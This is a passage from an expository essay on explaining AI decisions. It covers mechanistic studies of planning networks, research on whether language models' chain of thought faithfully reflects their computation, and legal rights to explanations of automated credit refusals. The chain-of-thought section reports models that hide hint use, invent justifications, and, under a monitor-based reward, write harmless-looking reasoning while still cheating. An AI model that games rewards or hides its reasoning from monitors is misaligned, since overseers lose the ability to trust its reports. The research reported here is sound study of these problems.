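The four steps of the Sokoban algorithm fit on less than half a page, though the network has more than a million weights. The description predicts that plans will favor straight lines and fade over long distances. An automated version of the analysis found similar path channels and connections in four other networks trained from different random initial weights, so the description covers more than one network.

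An even shorter description, that the network takes the shortest path, is usually right too, because shorter paths tend to connect first. But Taufeeque and colleagues found a case where it fails. They placed two partly finished paths in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each with two squares left to the target. The network took the longer path because it arrived with a stronger activation. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network took the shorter one. The network doesn't compare path lengths, so an explanation must include the competition between paths to predict both results.

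The longer description also has gaps. Twenty-one of the 96 channels have no label. The network sometimes works on one box, switches to another and then returns to the first, which saves steps, but the description doesn't cover what makes it switch. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also alter the plan for no apparent reason. A user who asked about one of these choices would get a correct account of how the network plans, but not the reason for the choice.

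It is unclear whether to call this search. The 2024 study defined search as generating several plans, evaluating them and picking the best. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this, partly because they couldn't find a value for each plan. The 2025 paper describes the same network as planning from both ends, with competing paths whose activations act somewhat like values. The descriptions differ because people had learned more about the network, whose weights hadn't changed. A reader therefore learns less from "it searches" than from the four steps.

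The two cases differ most in how much of the route to the output researchers have traced. In the Sokoban network, they followed the plan from the first marked squares to the channels that select the next action, and intervened at several points. In Leela's network, the best-understood part of the look-ahead is a connection in layer 12, and the last layer can still overturn its result. Jenner and colleagues found a real mechanism, but they studied only puzzles that the network solves, where the look-ahead and the chosen move agree, so they couldn't have seen how often something else overrides it.

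An explanation of a particular move also needs evidence about that move. Steering against safe play recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, but nobody has confirmed that a preference for safety was the cause in the other 28.3%. The preference may have been too strong for the steering to overcome, or the cause may have been different. A program that explained every forgotten puzzle with "it preferred safety" would sound equally convincing each time. Testing that explanation for a given move requires weakening the preference in that position and checking whether the network changes its choice.

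## A language model's written account of its reasoning

Leela's policy network produces no written reasoning, so researchers had to infer its look-ahead from its activations. A language model often writes hundreds or thousands of words before it answers, and those words look like an explanation of its answer. Whether they are one depends on which text a person is reading and how the model used it.

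### Three texts about one answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes input for the next. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. Before answering, a model may write that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 and that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. This text is called its chain of thought. Once the 13 is in the text, the network can read it there instead of working it out again. If it does, the text is part of the computation. But the network may already have computed 30 when it read the question, in which case the written steps contribute nothing to the answer.

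Users of commercial models usually see only a summary of the chain of thought. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how language models reason about a board game. They could analyze the reasoning of only 14 of their 27 models, because proprietary models return summaries that omit intermediate steps. A summary can misdescribe the chain of thought, which can itself misdescribe the model's computation.

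The third text is an explanation that someone requests afterward, for example by asking "How did you get 30?" The answer already exists, so this text cannot have caused it. The model may describe what it did, or produce the explanation people usually give for such an answer.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the circuits inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how the network computes 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths. One adds approximate values, something near 36 and something near 60, to get a rough sum. The other works out the last digit exactly, since 6 and 9 always give a 5. If the rough sum is between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

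When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which 6 + 9 makes 15 and the 1 carries over to the tens. This account justifies 95 in a way anyone can check, but it fails as a causal explanation because it leaves out the rough sum. Someone who believed it might also expect the model to add twenty-digit numbers just as reliably, because carrying works for numbers of any length. But a rough sum and a last digit don't determine the digits in between.

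Barez and colleagues list this example among the failures of chain of thought, although the model wrote its account after it had answered. The example is a good reason to distrust explanations given on request, but it doesn't show whether the model would have used the carried 1 if it had written the sum out first.

### Planted hints

Researchers test a model's chain of thought by asking the model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favors C. If the answer changes from A to C, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

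Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both are reasoning models, which are trained to write at length before they answer. Models without that training seem to acknowledge hints less often. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, 7%.

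In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the Anthropic experiment with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. Five were written hints, and the sixth moved the wrong option to the top of the list. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the answer suggested by a written hint, and in 69.7% of these it acknowledged the hint in its reasoning. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relation to model size.

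In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the Anthropic figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the two studies judged acknowledgment differently. The last difference matters a great deal, because Young judged the same cases in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint or merely mentioned it. The other method searched for telltale words and passed only the unclear cases to three other language models.

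| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and three models |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this letter | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

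The professor's rate differs by more than 40 points. The models probably mentioned the professor nearly always, then often argued for the answer as if they had found it independently. Whether that counts as disclosure depends on the definition used, so a figure such as 39% or 75% reflects the test as well as the model.

### What a missing hint shows

If a hint changed a model's answer but the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, the text is not a complete causal explanation. Someone who relied on it would wrongly expect the same answer without the hint. But the rest of the text may still have helped produce the answer. The hint may have led the model to look for arguments for the hinted option, and those arguments may then have led it to choose that option. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) likewise attributes part of the apparent unfaithfulness to incompleteness.

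In some of the cases where the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, the hint may have had no effect, and an accurate account would not name it as the cause. Models also change their answers by chance. When the wrong option was moved to the top of the list, models switched to it in only 186 of 5,976 runs. If chance alone causes about that many switches under every hint, it would account for more than a quarter of the 650 cases in which a model apparently followed its "earlier" answer.

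A written account can contain an invented reason, which is worse than omitting one. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The written solution appeared to derive 4 from an intermediate value of 0.8, but the researchers looked inside the network and found that the model had worked backward from 4, producing 0.8 because it led to that answer.

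Readers who see only the final answer learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion study, found that in 55.4% of hint-influenced cases the chain of thought contained words connected with the hint and the visible answer contained none. The reverse happened in 0.5% of cases. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did not mention a hint in any of its 819 answers. These figures need some caution because the prompt told the models to select exactly one option, so a very short answer would count as an omission. The search terms also included words such as "consistent" and "source", which occur in reasoning unrelated to a hint.

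### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

A chain of thought can be accurate and still come too late to affect the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At many points along each chain of thought, they tried to determine the final answer in three ways: by using a probe trained on the model's activations, by cutting the text off and making the model answer at once, and by asking another language model whether the text so far indicated an answer. If the first two methods succeed well before the third, the model has an answer that its text doesn't yet indicate.

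This happened on MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly test recall. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from the first step to the end. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in the model's eventual choice didn't change.

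On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe, which reads activations, and the text-reading model gained accuracy as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the gap on hard questions was larger than for DeepSeek-R1.

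Reasoning written after the probe becomes confident can still change the answer, so not all of it is theater. In another example, DeepSeek-R1 had to say what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote that the two versions differ, and it changed its answer. Until then, this response would have looked much like the one about the New World Order, and the two could be told apart only in hindsight. Reasoning that changes nothing may therefore still have served as a check.

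Stopping early works on average. When Boppana and colleagues ended the reasoning as soon as the probe was 95% confident, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97% of its accuracy on the easy questions and used 68% fewer tokens. They also argue that reconsidering or backtracking in the text reflects genuine doubt, because it was more common in the less confident responses (4.5 times per hundred steps, against 2.0). But it also appeared in the confident responses, and it didn't reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence.

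### Telling which steps matter

Even if some part of a chain of thought changes the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which part. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in solutions to math problems:

importance = (chance of the same final answer, given the text up to and including the step) − (the same chance, given only the text before the step)

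They estimated these chances by having the model finish the solution 50 times from each point and counting how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which changed nothing. Later it wrote, in almost the same words, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%.

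Such steps are rare. In the test problems for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model run here without its extended reasoning mode, only 1.8% of steps clearly shifted the chance by more than ten percentage points. Language models that read the solutions were poor at finding these steps. Du and colleagues then trained models for this task and checked the 0.5% of steps that the trained models rated most important. In solutions that ended in a wrong answer, 55–60% of the checked steps were important. In correct solutions the figure was 8–16%, although about 72% was possible given the noise in the measurements. Important steps may be easier to find in wrong solutions because these solutions often go wrong in the line that states the answer.

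A step can score zero and still be necessary. If a model always works out part of a logical formula correctly, writing that part down doesn't change its chance of getting the right answer, though a mistake there would make the answer wrong. Similarly, everyone expects a forced recapture in chess, but the combination fails without it. The measure therefore finds the points where the outcome was still uncertain, and an explanation may need other steps too.

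Important steps are less common in a model's reasoning when it is given a hint. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning mode on, 100 questions about whether someone had behaved wrongly. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one important step. With a hint, 15% did, because the answer was usually almost certain before the reasoning began.

### The search tree in the text

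Chen and colleagues tested a chain of thought that looks like the search of a chess engine. Their models played four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns, where a player may put a piece on any empty square. The models wrote out candidate moves, the opponent's likely replies and sometimes their own next moves. GPT-5 turned 9,696 of these texts into search trees. (Models that describe another program's search, like those that put Stockfish's lines into words, have a different task.)

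The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.78 plies, and no model averaged more than 3.48. Earlier research estimated that human players look four to six plies ahead, although it inferred their trees from their moves rather than from a text. Models that considered more candidate moves won more games, but looking further ahead made no measurable difference once the number of candidates was taken into account.

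Chen and colleagues then looked for the rule that best predicts a model's move from its own tree. Minimax scores the ends of the lines and works backward, while a "myopic" rule scores only the position right after each candidate move. The myopic rule predicted every model's moves better than minimax did. Only the myopic rule was right on 1,236 turns, and only minimax on 512.

A rule can predict a choice without describing its cause, so the researchers also deleted paragraphs from the reasoning of three models and had each model choose again using the remaining text.

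| Deleted paragraphs | Moves that changed, by model |
|---|---|
| The conclusion | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| The conclusion and everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The conclusion and everything about the most-discussed rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The conclusion and only the deeper analysis of the chosen move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |

The chain of thought clearly matters here, since deleting certain parts of it often changes the move, but the deeper lines hardly matter. Even with those lines restored, the moves changed in 3.7%, 2.1% and 2.4% of cases, so the lines themselves account for about two percentage points at most. If a model writes that a move wins because it creates a double threat two turns later, that may be true and may justify the move, as the knight fork justified the queen capture. But the model would probably have played the move without writing the explanation.

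The experiment has two weaknesses. First, deleting everything about a move also removes it from the list of candidates, so some of the large effect may come from the missing name rather than the missing reasons. Second, the model may reach a verdict by looking ahead but state it in a paragraph about the move itself, which remains when the deeper lines are deleted. The deeper lines could then have influenced the choice while the model was writing, even though it no longer needed them afterward.

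### When the model needs the text

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought counts as an explanation only if further tests support it. They require that each step affects the result, that the answer depends on the steps, that the text leaves out no important cause and that the reasoning is sound, but the text need not mention every internal calculation. They are concerned that researchers rely on such texts without testing them. They classed 217 of 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought as basing a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects the model's computation. These included 14 of 35 papers on medicine.

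METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Scott Emmons and colleagues replied in 2025 that the tests with hints are misleading because the tasks are too easy. Following a hint takes so little computation that the network can do it without writing anything. It may not be able to do a long calculation or make an elaborate plan that way, and then it has to write out the intermediate results. As Du and colleagues summarize the argument, reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

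The newer experiments mostly support this reply. Boppana and colleagues found that the text and the activations changed together on hard questions, at least in DeepSeek-R1. Du and colleagues found important steps in nearly all solutions to hard competition problems, but in fewer solutions to easy ones. Barez and colleagues accept that faithfulness has to be judged task by task.

But writing may help a model solve a problem even when the particular words don't matter. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which adding meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, let models solve problems they had previously failed. Every extra token gives the network another round of computation, whatever the token is. In other experiments, models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. A model may also write that the triangle's third side is 16 and a few lines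 later use the correct value, 13, without noting the change. The written steps would give the wrong perimeter, so the model must have reached the correct value some other way.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants. Someone who monitors a model for misconduct can benefit from a single revealing sentence, even if the text omits much else. But someone who asks why the model made a particular decision needs to know whether the stated reason affected it, which is hard to judge from the text alone. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of recognizing unfaithful reasoning on five datasets. For a Qwen3 model, a language model that read only the text averaged 57.5%, where guessing would give 50%, and a classifier that used the model's activations averaged 74.9%.

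### How training shapes the text

Training can also change what a model writes more than it changes what the model does. If developers penalize a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model may take fewer shortcuts, or it may take just as many and stop mentioning them. Someone who reads only the reasoning can't tell which has happened.

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded models for reasoning that a monitor rated harmless. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still cheating on the task. Without that reward, their reasoning had often revealed the cheating.

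A model's written reasoning may not stay informative even if it isn't trained directly. Šekrst's *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) relays a warning from other researchers that training on final answers can shape the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both. In the Anthropic hint study, training that rewarded only the outcome taught models to exploit hints, but according to Young they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

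## The reasons given for an automated refusal of credit

People who are refused credit often have a legal right to an explanation, unlike readers of a chain of thought. European and American law define that right differently, but neither requires the company to disclose everything its program computed.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK this information.

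The agency had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court held that this explanation wasn't enough. The agency supplied nothing further, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, concluded that the agency had done its duty. CK then went to a second court, which found clear signs that the agency's account was false. The information she had received indicated that her credit standing was very good, so anyone who relied on the explanation, though it was short and easy to follow, would have predicted the opposite decision.

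The second court appointed an expert, who thought CK should get her own data, the formula, the value the formula assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data count the same. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated with the same rule over a year, so that CK could check the explanation. Together, these disclosures amount to the program, its input and a set of test cases.

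In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and intelligibly enough for her to understand which of her data it used. The agency must do this however complex the calculation is. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet the standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court based this on the purpose of the right to an explanation. The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision, and they can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

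The Court rejected both the program and the trace as explanations. The word "actually" rules out a justification unrelated to how the agency reached its result. The agency also has to explain why the real profile differed from the one it gave CK. But the judgment doesn't require an explanation to reproduce the whole calculation, so it doesn't require what Rao's theorem shows to be impossible. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how much a change in CK's data would have changed the result, which is the kind of contrastive explanation Miller recommends.

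Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that EU law doesn't allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. CK may therefore receive a summary that she can't check herself, but someone independent of the agency can compare it with the formula.

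Article 15(1)(h) has applied since 2018, mainly to decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender can't always avoid it by having an employee sign the refusal. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes an earlier judgment from 2023, in which the same Court held that an agency's score can itself be the automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role.

### Up to four reasons in the United States

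Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to state the principal reasons when they refuse an application. According to the regulation's text, as quoted on BankersOnline, the reasons must be specific, and a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official guidance, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness is unclear, such as "age of automobile". However, the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, so the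 applicant learns which factors mattered but not how much they would have to change.

The lender also has to decide which factors were the principal ones. The guidance accepts at least two methods. One compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and the other compares it with the average among all applicants. The largest shortfalls become the reasons. The two methods can disagree, as in this invented example:

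| Factor | Applicant's score | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| Card debt | 10 | 12 | 15 |

The main reason is length of residence under the first method, with a shortfall of 10, and income under the second, with a shortfall of 20. Both answers are true, but they address different questions because each method compares the applicant with a different group. An applicant who is told only "income" can't tell which question the lender answered.

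A few refusals are simpler to explain. If a lender automatically turns down everyone who has declared bankruptcy, the notice has to name the bankruptcy, and that one fact fully explains the decision.

The duty to state reasons remains in force as of December 2026. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists a 2022 circular on credit decisions by complex algorithms, which the bureau withdrew in May 2025. Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents* describes the circular as a reminder to lenders that use AI of their duty to give notice. Its withdrawal didn't repeal the duty. An amendment to Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026, but none of the three changes described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the statement of reasons.

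Starting January 1, 2027, Colorado will also require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and to give them a way to correct mistakes, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. A full list of data is a poor summary of the reasons, but it makes a wrong entry much easier to find than a list of four reasons does.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

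The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a company or public body bases the decision on output from certain high-risk systems, and the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the leasing association Leaseurope notes.

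Article 86 can cover a decision by a loan officer who relies on a score but makes the final choice, because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organization, reads this as excluding Article 86 whenever the GDPR's right to an explanation applies. BEUC also argues that the Court's reading of "meaningful" should apply to the AI Act.

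It is less clear whether an applicant can use Article 86 yet. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave the article's starting date as August 2, 2026, but the EU then postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act's general starting date didn't change, but the requirements for the group that includes credit scoring moved to December 2, 2027. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so under the text of the law it has applied since August 2026.

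But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in use when those rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterward. A lender could argue on both grounds that Article 86 doesn't yet cover its scoring program, and perhaps won't until the lender replaces it.

The new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from November 20, 2026, gives borrowers a more certain way to get an explanation. According to SmarterArticles, whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision, and for a person to review it.

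### A short rule with a long reason

None of these laws specifies how much of a decision the stated reasons have to account for. Logic offers a strict standard. Suppose a lender describes each applicant by n yes-or-no facts, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and a function f turns them into "approve" or "refuse". A set S of these facts is a sufficient reason for the decision on x if

f(z) = f(x) for every z with zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S

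This means that everyone who shares those facts with the applicant gets the same decision, however else they differ. Under the automatic rule about bankruptcy, the bankruptcy alone is a sufficient reason. In the small chess tree with nine endpoints, the five scores in the certificate were a sufficient reason for the value 5, because the value would have been 5 whatever the other four scores were.

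Now suppose the lender uses 101 facts. Each favorable fact earns one point, and the lender approves anyone with at least 51 points. This rule weights the facts equally, as Dun & Bradstreet claimed to do with its data, and can be stated in one sentence.

An applicant with 50 points has 51 unfavorable facts. Together, these guarantee a refusal, because anyone who shares all 51 can earn at most 50 points. Any 50 of them would not be enough, because another applicant could share those 50 and have 51 favorable facts. Favorable facts can't help to guarantee a refusal, so although the rule is short, the smallest sufficient reason contains 51 facts. But the question "why was I refused rather than approved?" has a short answer, which is that one more favorable fact would have been enough.

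The contrast gets longer for weaker applicants, while the smallest sufficient reason stays the same length. Someone with 30 points needs 21 changes to pass. Any 51 of that person's 71 unfavorable facts guarantee the refusal, so there are more than 200 quadrillion smallest sufficient reasons, and a lender that had to give one would have no principled way to choose among them.

An American refusal letter would list perhaps four of the 51 unfavorable facts. If every other fact were as likely to be favorable as not, an applicant who shared those four would have about a 66% chance of refusal, compared with 50% for applicants in general. No four facts matter more than the rest under this rule. The most informative letter would say that the applicant had 50 points and needed 51, and attach the list of facts. The score alone is not enough under Regulation B, and rightly, because it doesn't show which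 facts lost the applicant points.

The one-change answer has a similar weakness. The applicant with 50 points could have passed if any one of 51 facts had been different, and the lender can choose which to mention. It could say that the applicant would have been approved with one fewer credit card, which they can act on, or at a different address, which might be grounds for a complaint. Both are true, but a lender that wants to avoid complaints will mention the credit card. Someone who wants to contest the decision needs to be able to choose the change and ask what would have happened.

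An explanation of a refusal shows at most what caused it. SmarterArticles reports an argument by three researchers in Germany that the most popular explanation methods can't show whether a decision was wrong. An applicant who learns that they lost the decisive point because of their address would still need evidence about whether people at that address repay their loans to judge whether the refusal was wrong.

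### Finding the smallest reason

The smallest sufficient reason is easy to find under the 101-point rule, since one only has to count. It can be much harder to find in other models, including some that people consider easy to understand.

In a decision tree, the answers along an applicant's path are always a sufficient reason for the decision, but some of them may be unnecessary. Suppose a tree first checks whether the applicant owns a home, then checks for bankruptcy in either case, and refuses everyone who has been bankrupt. The path for a bankrupt homeowner includes both facts, although the bankruptcy alone is enough for a refusal. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves that for some functions every decision tree has paths with unnecessary facts, and that the number of these facts can grow without limit.

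A program can remove such facts one at a time, keeping a fact only if the remaining facts would not guarantee the verdict without it. This is fast for a tree, because the program only has to check which verdicts remain reachable. The result depends on the order of removal. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has been bankrupt and anyone with neither a job nor savings, and an applicant has been bankrupt and has no job or savings. If the program removes the bankruptcy first, it ends with the lack of a job and the lack of savings. If it removes either of those first, it ends with the bankruptcy alone.

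In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues proved how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient reason for a decision and the smallest change that reverses it. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but a method that always found one quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. In the table below, "fast" means that the time grows only moderately with the size of the model.

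| Model | Smallest sufficient reason | Smallest change that reverses the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted points with a pass mark | Fast | Fast |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Fast |
| Neural network with several layers | Harder still, as far as anyone knows | NP-complete |

The contrast is easier to find for a decision tree because a program can go through the paths that end in approval, count how many facts on each differ from the applicant's, and report the path with the fewest differences. A sufficient reason is a set of facts that guarantees the result whatever the other facts are. For a neural network, even checking a proposed sufficient reason is hard, since some unusual combination of the remaining facts might reverse the decision.

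These results describe the worst case as models grow. If a model uses thirty yes-or-no facts, a computer can check a proposed reason by trying at most about a billion combinations. But credit models may use hundreds of facts, many of them numbers, which makes trying every combination infeasible.

### Allowing a small chance of error

Since a guaranteed reason can be too long to read, one could settle for facts that make the decision very likely. A set of facts is then acceptable if at least a share δ of the people who have those facts get the same decision. In the 101-point example, if each of the other facts is favorable half the time, independently of the rest, the list shrinks considerably:

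| Required probability of refusal | Unfavorable facts needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 51 |
| 99.9% | 27 |
| 99% | 21 |
| 95% | 16 |

Accepting an error of 1% removes 30 of the 51 facts, but the size of the reduction depends on who the other applicants are. If 70% of the remaining facts were favorable, a 95% chance of refusal would require 38 facts instead of 16. A lender would need to know how facts occur together among real applicants, and a list could become inadequate when the applicants change.

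Probable reasons can also mislead in a way that guaranteed ones can't. If an explanation lists 16 of the unfavorable facts about an applicant with 50 points, a refusal looks about 96% likely. If it also lists the 50 favorable facts, 35 facts are left open, and a single favorable one among them would bring approval, so the chance of refusal falls to about one in 34 billion. Both lists are true of the applicant. Adding more true facts to a guaranteed reason never undoes the guarantee.

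Because of this, removing facts one at a time can also stop at a long list when a much shorter one would do. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* that, for decision trees, no fast method can always find even a list from which nothing can be removed, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution. That task is easy when no errors are allowed, so tolerating errors makes the reasons shorter but harder to find. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) shows that for logical circuits, which are special cases of neural networks, even coming reasonably close to the shortest list is infeasible in general.

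Models that add up weighted points are again an exception. In *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) found a fast way to explain them if the required probability is allowed to shift slightly.

### Rudin's case for simple models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that lenders, courts and hospitals shouldn't try to explain complex models if a simple one would do. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) mainly criticizes explanations that consist of a second, simpler model built to imitate the first. Nobody would need the original if the imitation always agreed with it. An imitation that agrees in 90% of cases is wrong about the original in the other 10%, and someone who receives the explanation can't tell which group they are in.

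Rudin rejects as a myth the usual defense of complex models, that they are more accurate, where the data consist of meaningful columns such as income and payment history. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Three rules about age, sex and prior offenses predicted arrests in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS did. Rudin suggests that many models often fit the same data almost equally well, and that a simple one is then likely to be among them. She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule she proposes would require anyone who sells a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

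Her first argument doesn't apply to every explanation of a complex model. A sufficient reason or a smallest change computed from the model itself is exactly right about the output, though it covers only part of the model's behavior. But Barceló and colleagues' results show how hard such exact answers are to compute for neural networks, which gives lenders another reason to prefer a points system. A simple public rule also lets applicants choose their own contrasts, since someone who knows the 101-point rule and their own 101 facts can check the refusal and test any change without asking the lender. The Court's objection to handing over a complex formula would hardly apply to such a simple rule.

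Evidence on how much accuracy interpretable models lose mostly favors Rudin, with exceptions that matter to banks. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven standard machine learning models with seven additive models, which give each factor its own curve and add up the results. Across 20 datasets and 68,500 runs, they found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Cost of Explainability in AI* (Dessain, Bentaleb and Vinas, 2023) measured the difference in money, using more than 50,000 real loans and other credit exposures. The best black box earned 0.15 to 0.20 percentage points more per year than the best interpretable model, or €15 to €20 on every €10,000 lent. A large bank would notice the difference, but a legislator could reasonably decide that applicants' ability to check a refusal is worth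 that much.

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) argues that banning complex models is wasteful if they perform sufficiently better than transparent ones and lenders' interests don't differ too much from the public's. In its data on consumer lending, complex models did better than fully transparent ones, for both lender and regulator, when the regulator used explanation tools aimed at a specific concern, such as racial disparities. This is a good argument about supervising a lender's decisions as a whole, but it is less useful to a single applicant, who needs to understand one refusal and has no such tools.

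A simple model doesn't necessarily make people better at catching its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Those who saw a clear model with few factors were better at predicting its output. But when the model made a large error on an unusual apartment, people who could see how it worked were worse at noticing and correcting the error, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them. A loan officer with a transparent scorecard may have the same problem, though an applicant checking only their own file has more reason to look closely.
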